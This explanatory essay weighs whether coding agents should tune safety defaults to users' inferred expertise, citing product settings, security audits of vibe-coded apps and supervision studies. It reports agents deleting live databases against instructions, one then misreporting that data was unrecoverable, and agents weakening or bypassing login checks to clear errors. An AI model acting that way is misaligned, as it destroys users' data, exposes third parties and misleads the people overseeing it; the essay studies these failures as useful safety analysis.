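# Should Coding Agents Adjust Their Safety Defaults to the Inferred Expertise of Their Users?

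## What are a coding agent's safety defaults, and what would it mean to fit them to the user?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also acts on a computer by editing files, running commands and calling other services, such as a database or a web host. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Mistral's Vibe Code. Professional engineers use them, and so do people who have never programmed, who describe the software they want and then run the result to see whether it works, reading little of the code. This is called vibe coding.

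Some of a coding agent's actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or putting a password on a public web page. Users can tell the agent in advance how to handle risky steps, with a setting or an instruction. The agent's safety default is what it does when they haven't. In principle, an agent could guess how much its user knows and adjust that default to match, taking more care with people who seem to be beginners.

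Suppose a florist and a database engineer each type the same request, "clear out the old customer table and put the new version live". A table is a set of records in a database, here with one row per customer, and "live" means on the system that real customers use. The request is ambiguous. "The old customer table" could be an outdated copy of the customer list or a list of former customers. "Clear out" could mean emptying the table, deleting it, or moving its records to an archive. "The new version" might be a table or a whole website. The engineer probably knows which of these they mean, whether a backup exists, and that a deleted table can't be recovered without one. The florist may assume that deleted records can be restored, as they can from a recycle bin.

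### What happens in one turn

A coding agent's model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the program around it carries out the action and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and this repeats until it judges the job finished and reports to the user. For the request above, the agent might take a few harmless looks through the project, then run a command that deletes the table, then deploy the new software to the live server. Safety measures can enter this loop at five points.

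The sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and services the agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model is badly wrong about what a command will do. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give an example. A Claude Code user can write a rule that forbids the agent's file-reading tool to open the folder of login keys, but the rule doesn't stop an ordinary shell command from printing the same files. Blocking that command requires a sandbox that denies access to the folder.

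A permission prompt lets the user allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, Vibe Code users can deny an action or allow it once, for the rest of the session, or always. Choosing "always" auto-approves actions of that kind from then on. How much a prompt protects users depends on whether they understand the action. For example, `DROP TABLE customers_old` is a clear warning only to someone who knows that it deletes a table.

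In automated review, a second model checks each proposed action in the user's place and allows or blocks it. OpenAI's reason for keeping the reviewer separate is that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

The agent can also stop and ask a question. Asking "Which customer table do you mean?" is a safety measure, and arguably the best one for this request. The permission settings can affect how often the agent asks, though. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's auto mode, which uses automated review, nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. So a user who is spared the permission prompts may also get fewer clarifying questions.

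The remaining default is the security of the code the agent writes. A customer page that lets any visitor read everyone's home address stays dangerous after the agent has finished, and the other safeguards mostly don't catch it. Claude Code, Codex and Vibe Code all allow ordinary edits inside the project folder without an approval prompt. Cursor's *Run Modes* applies automated review to shell commands, connected outside tools and web fetches. There are exceptions, such as Claude Code's reviewer blocking the removal of a test that guards a login check, but avoiding ordinary carelessness in new code is largely left to the model that writes it.

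### How the products ship in late 2026

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with automated review in place of most approval prompts. Current versions start interactive sessions that way on every plan. OpenAI has been more conservative with Codex. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop users have to enable the looser modes in the settings before they can select them.

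| Product | Starting mode | Runs without asking the user | Meets a prompt or a block | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Edits in the project folder, and other actions that pass automated review | Production deployments, database migrations, irreversible deletion of files older than the session, and much else | Anthropic |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Edits and routine commands in the workspace | Internet use, and anything beyond the workspace | OpenAI |
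| Cursor | Auto-review, for new users | Calls on an approved list, shell commands that fit in the sandbox, and calls that pass automated review | Calls that the reviewer blocks, if the agent still wants to make them | Cursor |
| Vibe Code | Accept-edits | File edits and some read-only commands | Other shell commands and sensitive tools | Mistral |

Sandbox defaults also differ. Codex has its sandbox on by default, and Cursor runs shell commands in one where it can. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. UT Austin warns its students about this, and some of them had presumably assumed that a newly installed agent could reach only their project.

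None of these companies documents a default that changes with the user's inferred expertise. Claude Code takes its starting mode from a command-line flag if there is one, then from a settings file, then from a built-in default. The built-in default varies with the software version, whether a person is at the keyboard, and the organisation. For example, if an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, its sessions start in the manual mode, which asks before most actions. GitHub (2026) offers automated review in its Copilot agent as one of several modes the user can select. Mistral bases its advice on the task and suggests the mode that asks before every tool for "exploring an unfamiliar codebase". Users decide when that applies.

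Cursor comes closest to explaining what it adapts to instead of user expertise. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a reviewer that is more lenient when the security stakes are low, more cautious when they are high, and checks whether the user's request justifies the action. The reviewer therefore considers consequences and intent, but not the user's competence. Auto-review is on by default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on, but this difference comes from how Cursor rolled out the feature. New users of Cursor can be experienced engineers.

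One default does adapt to the project. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an older guide, Codex checks on launch whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a tool such as Git keeps its past states. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there; otherwise, it recommends read-only access. This makes sense because version control makes many mistakes reversible. Beginners are probably less likely to use version control, so Codex may recommend read-only access to a fair number of them without inferring their expertise.

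Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, writes that the desktop form of OpenAI's ChatGPT Work feels like Codex "re-skinned to be less intimidating to non-software-developers". Users sort themselves by choosing which product to open. The safety settings seem to be the same in both, because OpenAI's permissions guide describes one set of modes for ChatGPT on the desktop and Codex.

All of this concerns documented settings. A model might still become chattier or more careful in response to how someone writes, even if no company planned it.

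### The same request under these defaults

In Claude Code, automated review would probably block the deployment for both the florist and the engineer. In Vibe Code, both would see a prompt containing a shell command. In Codex and Cursor, the outcome depends largely on where the data is stored. A command that reaches a remote database needs network access, which triggers a prompt in Codex and usually a review in Cursor. But small websites often keep their database in a single file. If that file is in the project folder, both sandboxes allow the agent to write to it, so a command that empties the customer table could run without a prompt unless the model requests confirmation. A flower shop seems more likely to have this setup than a company with a database engineer.

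A user's knowledge can still change the outcome. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to clear a block in Claude Code by replying in the conversation has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) doesn't clear the block, because it doesn't name the branch. An engineer who replies "yes, drop customers_old on the production server" has a decent chance of getting through, while a florist who replies "yes, go ahead" probably doesn't. The rule is the same for both, but it is easier to satisfy for people who know what they are approving. It doesn't reliably test for that knowledge, since the florist can copy the table's name from the agent's message.

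### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" and "novice" are ambiguous here because a user can know a lot about one part of the job and nothing about another. Programming experience is how much someone knows about writing and running software, including its security. Task expertise is how well they understand the problem they want to solve, which may have nothing to do with programming. Tool experience is how much they have used this agent or similar ones.

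An accountant who wants a script to reconcile a ledger with bank statements may know exactly what it must do, including which entries should match, how to treat a payment that clears the following month, and what size of discrepancy matters. An agent that explained reconciliation to them would waste their time. But the same accountant may paste an access key for the firm's bank feed into the script, not knowing that the key works like a password and that anyone who gets a copy of the file also gets the key. They could make this mistake even if all their messages sounded precise and professional.

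Tool experience can mislead in the same way. Someone who has vibe-coded thirty small apps may know every mode and shortcut in Claude Code but not know what a database migration is. An engineer on their first day with an agent can read any command it proposes, but may not realise how broadly it will interpret a loose instruction.

For the decision to delete a table, programming experience matters most because it lets a person see the danger in a command. Below, an "apparent novice" is a user who the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, doesn't know enough to assess a risk.

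The Texas slides offer an intuitive case for fitting safety defaults to expertise. The instructor shows students the settings on the instructor's own laptop, which auto-approve every shell command except about twenty forbidden ones, and then tells them not to start there. The loose settings are tolerable because the instructor commits and pushes everything that matters, so that copies exist elsewhere, and reads through the changes afterwards. Students wouldn't pick up those habits by copying the settings file, so they start with tighter rules. The instructor is fitting the defaults by hand and knows who the students are, while an agent often has little more to go on than a few typed sentences.

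### What the agent could change

Suppose the agent judges the florist to be a novice. It could act more cautiously by copying the table before changing it, testing the new version where customers can't see it, or asking which table the florist means. This caution would mostly help the florist, but it could annoy an engineer and occasionally be a mistake. If the engineer is clearing the table to erase personal data that the business no longer has the right to hold, a backup would keep that data.

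The agent could explain more. It might tell the florist that the next step permanently deletes the customers' names and addresses and that it has found no backup, instead of showing a line of database code. The florist can read this in a few seconds and still makes the decision.

The agent could also refuse to delete anything on a live system for someone who doesn't seem to understand the consequences, or insist on a backup first. Refusal takes the decision away from the user, so a wrong guess about the user does more harm here. Agents already refuse some requests regardless of who asks. Anthropic built Claude Code's reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even on request. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If refusals were fitted to expertise, the agent would accept a request from the engineer and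 refuse the same request from the florist.

Today's products combine a common set of defaults with settings that users can change, within whatever limits their employer imposes. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, for instance, presents the file and network limits as ones the user controls. From there, designers could go in three directions:

- **Adapt to the inferred user.** The agent should estimate what the person knows and be more careful, more explanatory or more restrictive with an apparent novice.
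- **Let users choose.** The agent should take its level of caution from what people set for themselves, or learn it from the choices they make, without judging their competence.
- **Protect everyone alike.** The agent should match its safeguards to the danger of the action, so that the customer table gets the same protection whether a florist or a database engineer asks to clear it out.

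## What goes wrong when inexperienced people build software with agents?

The common worry is that experienced developers can inspect what an agent writes, while people with little programming knowledge have trouble seeing what is wrong with it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies, says roughly this. The worry is plausible, and it is the main reason to treat the florist differently from the database engineer, but direct tests of it are hard to find. Researchers have surveyed how people work, audited finished applications, and run experiments on people who could already program. None of the studies below compares non-programmers' software with professionals' software.

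### The same doubts about the code, different habits

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe-code, in three groups of 54. The non-developers had no formal training in programming. The novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and the professionals wrote or reviewed code as part of a job or research. Participants mostly rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

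Fawzy and colleagues asked all three groups six questions about code quality, such as whether AI-generated code looks correct while hiding deeper problems, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. So the non-developers weren't naive about AI code in general. But the questions didn't mention security, and someone can believe that AI code is often flawed without knowing that a customer page needs a check on who is reading it.

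The groups differed more in what they do when something breaks. These are the median answers:

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
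| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant but not large. Group membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and about 7% in answers about giving up.

Fawzy and colleagues also asked how often people check the code before they use it. About 45% of professionals answered "always", and about 45% of novices answered "often". Only non-developers answered "never". The last two rows of the table cover nearly the same behaviour but show no difference between the groups, so only one of the three questions provides evidence that professionals check more.

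The debugging result fits what other researchers have seen. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed vibe coding in which one non-professional pasted 31 consecutive error messages back to the AI.

To find what drives the differences, Fawzy and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It included the group label and three measures of practice: weekly hours of vibe coding, how long the person had been vibe coding, and weekly hours of coding without AI. Once practice was accounted for, the label no longer predicted anything. People who coded more without AI checked more and re-prompted less, and each step up the scale of hours changed the odds by about 15%. People who had vibe-coded for longer also re-prompted less. No factor significantly predicted giving up in confusion,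 which showed the widest gap in the table.

Experience still matters, because hours spent writing code by hand are experience. But we learn little from the label "professional" once we know how much somebody programs. A manager who last wrote code in 2015 might tick the same box as an engineer who writes it every day.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this survey. Every answer is self-reported, and professionals presumably know they are expected to say they "always" check. The experience labels are also unreliable. Of 96 people who classified their own experience twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time. Three quarters of the participants used ChatGPT, while only one of the 54 non-developers used Cursor. Much of the survey therefore probably describes people who get code from a chatbot, which, unlike an agent, can't delete their database.

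### What is wrong with the finished applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined the applications themselves. The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They identified these by traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a platform that builds websites from descriptions. They then picked 200 at random from the web applications that were live online. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws in them. The researchers removed duplicates and false alarms, and two of them reviewed the rest by hand, confirming 1,186 vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

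Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Those 182 had a median of six, and the researchers rated about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity.

Broken access control was the most common type of flaw, affecting 64% of the applications. These applications don't check whether a person has the right to see or change the data they request, so any visitor might be able to read a customer page, for example. Injection flaws affected 54%. They let an attacker enter commands, because the application treats text typed by a visitor as part of a command or a web page. Authentication failures, which are faulty checks on who somebody is, affected just over half. In one application, the agent had left itself a note to add the password check later. Nobody added it, and the live site logged in anyone who entered a registered email address.

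Lovable had already had a well-known case of broken access control. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Websites that Lovable generated stored data in databases that relied on row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. The rules were too weak, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. The owner of a site with this flaw can log in, see the right records, and conclude that the site works.

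Deng and colleagues read the code and its history to work out how each vulnerability came about, and sorted them into eight failure modes:

| Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 | The agent omits a protection that the user never asked for, such as a check on the server |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | The agent picks an insecure shortcut because it is good enough for a demonstration |
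| Incomplete change propagation | 110 | The agent protects new parts of the application and leaves the old ones open, or the reverse |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 | The agent gets rid of an error by weakening a security check |
| User-dependent security | 72 | The agent leaves a step to the user, who doesn't do it |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 | The agent postpones a task and never returns to it |
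| Hallucination | 13 | The agent relies on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented encryption function |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent complies |

Users visibly contributed to only two of these, the steps left to them and the insecure instructions, which together account for 81 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. The 81 is likely an undercount, because an instruction typed into a chat usually leaves no trace in the code. Still, more than half of the vulnerabilities, 658, came from the agent failing to follow rules that nobody had mentioned. A user who knows such a rule can ask for it or notice that it is missing, but one who doesn't has to rely on the agent.

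The function-fix failures seem especially bad for someone who pastes in error messages until the errors stop. Suppose a login check produces an error. The agent can make the error go away by fixing the check or by removing it, and both look like success to the user. In one of the audited applications, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code.

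We can't attribute these results to amateurs, because Deng and colleagues didn't determine who built the applications. Many professionals use Claude Code, and people outside the software industry are unlikely to put their work in public GitHub repositories. The audit also didn't include applications written by people, so we don't know how much of the 91% is due to vibe coding.

Programmers skilled enough to contribute to serious projects also make mistakes of this kind. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 186 features from real open-source projects, all of which human programmers had originally written with a vulnerability. The agents did badly too. The best combination of agent and model, using a model from mid-2025, produced working code for 57% of the tasks and secure code for about 12%.

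### Does experience predict secure code?

*Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (Acar, Stransky et al., 2017), which predates AI coding assistants, gave 307 active GitHub users the same security-related programming tasks. Both the security of their code and whether it worked varied with their years of experience. Being a professional rather than a student made no significant difference, and neither did a background in security.

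For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to build the registration page of a photo-sharing site. Some of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage, and others didn't mention it. According to *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, 17 freelancers delivered secure code, 25 did not, and one was excluded for suspecting a study. The freelancers did about as well as students had done on a similar task. Asking for security made a significant difference. Among the students, 12 of the 20 who were asked stored the passwords securely, compared with none of the 20 who weren't.

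Some freelancers tried to protect the passwords with Base64, an encoding that looks scrambled but that anyone can quickly reverse. Seven years later, Deng and colleagues found an AI agent making the same mistake with login tokens, with a comment in the code marking it as for a demo.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of AI assistants. It compared 33 people who had access to an early OpenAI coding model with 14 who worked without an assistant; most participants were students. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks and were more confident that it was secure. Today's models are so much better that this result shouldn't be applied to them. The effect of experience is more relevant here, but it was borderline. With all five tasks pooled, people who had taken a security class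 wrote more secure answers (p = 0.049, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off), while the benefit of years of programming narrowly missed the cut-off (p = 0.059). People without security experience also copied more from the assistant on some tasks. On the database task, they copied 25% of its answers, compared with 7% for people with security experience.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment that gives a clearer estimate. The researchers paid 159 developers to write part of a small web application with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then scored each of the 138 working submissions on five security checks.

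Programming experience helped modestly. An additional standard deviation, about five years in this sample, raised the odds of passing a check by 23%. By rough arithmetic, that adds a quarter of a point to an average score of about two out of five. Security experience didn't help. Developers who reported some averaged 1.95 and those who reported none averaged 2.20, although the difference wasn't significant after accounting for the other factors. Some mistakes were nearly universal. In every group, more than nine in ten submissions were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website gets a logged-in user's browser to submit a request the user never intended.

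A security background helped in Perry's experiment, made no difference in Acar's, and was associated with slightly worse results in Jost's. So asking users whether they have security training would apparently do little to help an agent predict how secure their code will be.

None of these three experiments involved an agent. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) observed 14 engineers using one, Google's command-line Gemini CLI, though all were professionals. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, even though some had discussed the relevant dangers in an interview minutes earlier. Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One, with two years' experience, noticed that the generated code took the user's identity from the submitted data, which let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other, with three years' experience,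 found a problem by asking the agent whether there were any more security concerns.

Catching the first problem required the ability to read code. The florist could catch the second without that ability by typing the same question, but would have to think to ask it.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who did well. That describes their sessions fairly, but their sample was unlikely to reveal an effect of experience, because there were only two successes and everyone had between one and five years in the job. Writing requests like an expert may not help much either. When Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of their vulnerabilities, detailed technical requests reproduced them more often than short, plain ones did.

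Years of programming seem to make code a little more secure, and asking for security can matter more, at least for passwords. But all of these experiments left out complete beginners, the people this question is about. Perry and colleagues screened out anyone who couldn't read a simple loop, and Jost's least experienced participants had a year of development experience. The weak effect between two years and ten is little evidence about the step from zero to two, where the effect could easily be much bigger.

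### Two deleted databases

Writing secure code is also a different skill from spotting a destructive command. Two widely reported accidents show what people need to know to spot one.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding platform. Lemkin knew the software business well but was not a programmer. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database despite clear instructions to change nothing without permission. It then wrongly said that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin got the records back using Replit's rollback feature.

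The missing knowledge here is fairly basic for an engineer. An agent with write access to a live database can delete it even if the user has told it not to, so the standard protection is to have the agent work on a separate copy. After the accident, Replit's chief executive promised to make this separation automatic, which would protect users who have never heard of the practice.

The second accident happened in early 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, an experienced engineer who runs DataTalks.Club, a site with data engineering courses. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a list of the ones it manages. He was working on a new computer that didn't have this list, so the agent started creating duplicates of things that already existed. During the clean-up, the agent obtained the old list, which described the real system, and ran the command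 that deletes everything on it. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of course submissions, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

Preventing this required knowing that the command deletes whatever is on the current list, and that automatic backups can disappear along with their database. Reading the list before approving the command, keeping a backup elsewhere, or turning on the setting that blocks database deletion would each have been enough. Grigorev was well equipped to understand how the command worked but didn't use that knowledge when it mattered, and he afterwards blamed relying too much on the agent.

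This complicates the case for adapting to expertise. An agent that relaxed its safety defaults for experts would have given Grigorev weaker safeguards than Lemkin, even though Grigorev's loss was harder to undo.

### Harm to the builder and harm to everyone else

When an agent wipes the only copy of someone's novel-writing app, the person who took the risk suffers the loss. Other mistakes harm people who never chose to use an agent and may not know that one was involved.

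Deng and colleagues found both harm to builders and harm to other people. In one application, the user's written instructions told the agent to put a secret OpenAI access key into the code and "protect" it with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a place or two. Anyone who reverses the cipher can use the key at the builder's expense. A live platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information. Another application saved backups of its database as ordinary files, on the assumption that the user would keep them out of the public copy of the code. The user published them on GitHub, exposing other people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

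The most common vulnerabilities tend to be of the second kind. Access control mainly matters when an application holds things that only some people should see, which usually means it holds data about several people. The same is true of the Lovable flaw. Data loss can be of either kind, or both. When Grigorev lost a working system, the students lost the coursework they had submitted to it over two and a half years.

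Inexperienced builders probably endanger fewer strangers per project, because more of what they make is for themselves. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobbies and 28% for work, compared with 35% and 69% of professionals. About one in six non-developers reported using it for production work, meaning software in real use on the job, compared with one in three professionals. One in six is still a lot of people, and the florist would be among them. A flower shop's customer table contains names, addresses and perhaps who sends flowers to whom, and the customers bear much of the risk if it leaks.

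## How does experience change the way people supervise an agent?

Grigorev's expertise didn't protect the course database. If his case was unusual, and experienced people normally watch an agent more closely than beginners do, an agent could reasonably give them looser safety defaults. But if experience mostly leads people to stop watching, looser defaults would remove a safeguard when users are also paying less attention.

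The largest dataset on this comes from Anthropic, whose researchers analysed millions of interactions with its agents. The Greek Courier reprints their study as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The relevant part compares people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they have had.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, so the agent never waited for the user's permission. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

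The researchers think experienced users supervise differently, not necessarily less. Users who approve each step can object at every prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Those who have turned the prompts off let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. On this reading, the higher interruption rate is a sign that experienced users are still watching. The researchers also advise against rules requiring a human to approve every action, because these would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

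Part of the rise in interruptions follows almost automatically from auto-approval, because a user who isn't asked for approval has to interrupt to object. But this probably doesn't explain all of it. If people's habits under each setting had stayed the same and only the share of auto-approved sessions had changed, from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others to raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both types of session have the same number of turns, but such a wide gap seems unlikely. Either people also became quicker to interrupt, or they took on work that needed more intervention.

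The same study offers some support for the second possibility. Across 500,000 sessions, users interrupted more often when the task was more complex, and the researchers suspect that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. So an experienced user might interrupt more often just because they are rebuilding a payment system while the beginner is changing the colour of a button.

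Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff were presumably gaining experience during those months. The two results are compatible, because interventions per session and interruptions per turn are different measures, and the agent itself was improving. But we can't treat a rising interruption rate as the normal result of practice.

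Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop earlier. The study came out in February 2026, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions was a very heavy user, averaging nearly five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent, or lost a database because of it early on, had probably left by then. If the people who stay are the ones who liked auto-approve from the start, the auto-approve rate would rise with experience even if nobody changed a setting. Following the same people over time would settle this, but the published rates pool all users at each level of experience.

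The study measures experience with the tool, not with programming, so a veteran database engineer counts as a new user on their first day. In separate economic research, Anthropic found that expertise in the subject of the work, rather than coding proficiency, made people more effective with Claude Code.

Finally, the product has changed since the study. Claude Code then asked for approval by default, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the move to auto-approve may just be users adjusting the settings to their taste. Since the switch to automated review in August 2026, most new users start with few approval prompts, a setup many heavy users chose in 2025. We can't tell from the February figures whether these beginners interrupt as often as the heavy users did, or hardly ever.

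### What gets a yes, and what gets a glance

An interruption rate also doesn't reveal what people were thinking. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, we have some direct testimony. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. The respondents' stated rules are sensible:

| Response to a permission request | Share of respondents |
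|---|---|
| More likely to grant if the agent will only read | 98% |
| More likely to grant in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to grant if the access is clearly limited | 81% |
| More likely to grant if they trust the tool or its vendor | 57% |
| Less likely to grant if it deletes files | 69% |
| Less likely to grant if it doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
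| Would never grant administrator ("root") access | 56% |
| Would never grant deletion | 23% |

The florist could apply some of these rules. "Did I ask for anything like this?" is a good question that takes no programming experience. But most of the other rules only work if the user can read the command.

People who know the rules don't always apply them. Only 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while about a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit it. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing enough similar requests.

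Trust has a similar effect after approval, with about a third of respondents watching less closely once the agent has performed reliably several times. This is reasonable up to a point, since repeated harmless commands don't each need as much scrutiny as the first. But a good record on small edits is weak evidence of how the agent will handle its first database migration. Most respondents seem to recognize this, as 70% pay more attention when the work is important or risky.

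Deadlines can undo this. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and shipping the agent's code after it passed a test, without reading any of it. Others approve without much thought when they are in a rush. Important releases are often rushed, so there may well be no time to check the ones that most need it.

Approval rates in Claude Code look similar. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August they approved 97%. Most of these requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a problem in itself. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. And in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

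This is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. An engineer who clicks "allow" on forty commands in a row might have judged each one and agreed with it, or might have been tired, in a hurry, or relying on a sandbox that made all forty harmless. An agent that learns from approvals receives the same record of clicks in all of these cases, but only the first is a good reason to let it run the forty-first command on a live server.

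The same doubt applies to the rise in auto-approve. Some people presumably turn it on after considering what the agent can reach and accepting the risk, while others just want the prompts to go away. One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

The survey doesn't show whether people with more years in the job behave differently. Salerno and colleagues asked respondents about their professional experience, which ranged from under two years to over sixteen, but they don't break down the results by experience. They say they can't compare respondents by seniority or other factors because they kept the background questions to a minimum.

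The interviews list each person's background, but there is no obvious pattern linking experience to how people supervise the agent. The developer who shipped unread code under a deadline is a senior with six to ten years in the industry, but under six months with AI tools. Another senior with the same range of experience described "just cross[ing] my fingers". One of the two people with two years or less also skims permission requests, but steps in when the agent claims to have changed something without showing the change. One of the two most experienced people, however, refuses administrator commands and deletions outright. Eighteen interviews can't establish a trend, but they show that a long career doesn't guarantee careful approvals.

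### Reading the plan and the result

The evidence from observing professionals at work is more favorable. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* reports on 13 developers, with 3 to 25 years of professional experience, who were observed using agents on tasks of their own choosing in the second half of 2025. Eleven controlled the design, usually by writing the plan themselves, and nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made.

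All nine were working on something they knew well. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and what the program did when it ran, and two of them rejected extra software packages that the agent tried to install. The thirteenth wrote their own code and used the agent mainly for explanations. So even among professionals, close reading of the code depended on how well they knew the task. An engineer who moves from databases to web design may supervise a little more like the florist, though with a better sense of what to distrust.

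The study included nobody with less than three years of experience, so it can't show that professionals supervise better than beginners. The sessions also lasted only 45 minutes, and a researcher asked questions throughout. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so participants might supervise less carefully under ordinary work pressure, such as the three-hour deadline one of Salerno's interviewees faced.

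Professionals review every change, while heavy users of Claude Code turn approvals off. These habits are compatible, because someone can let an agent edit files freely and read the edits afterwards, and may also have read the plan beforehand. This would explain why users reject so many plans and so few individual requests. An experienced person can give useful input on a plan, such as whether the customer records belong in a separate table, but not on a request to list the files in a folder.

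Salerno's respondents describe the same range of methods, and many use more than one. Around 69% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works, 52% check the result at the end, and 51% set limits in advance. But 40% also let the agent run with little active monitoring, so not everyone who stops approving steps necessarily starts watching instead.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that expertise improves supervision. Unlike the other studies, it compares people with different levels of data-science expertise on the same task with the same agent. The 20 participants, all professionals, took a hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted leaving the test unfinished so that they could break the problem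 into parts and scrutinise the agent's output. The sample is small, and thinking aloud may itself make people more careful.

But experts can also check less than they appear to. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers adding features to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot. The groups who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. One developer passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution. The researchers present these findings only as descriptions of ten people. Asking the agent to check its work is still worthwhile, and the engineer in the previous section found a security problem that way, but it becomes risky when it replaces the person's own review.

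Experts also defer on questions of judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with Claude Code. Anthropic summarises the trial in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). At four points in the analysis, the specialists had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

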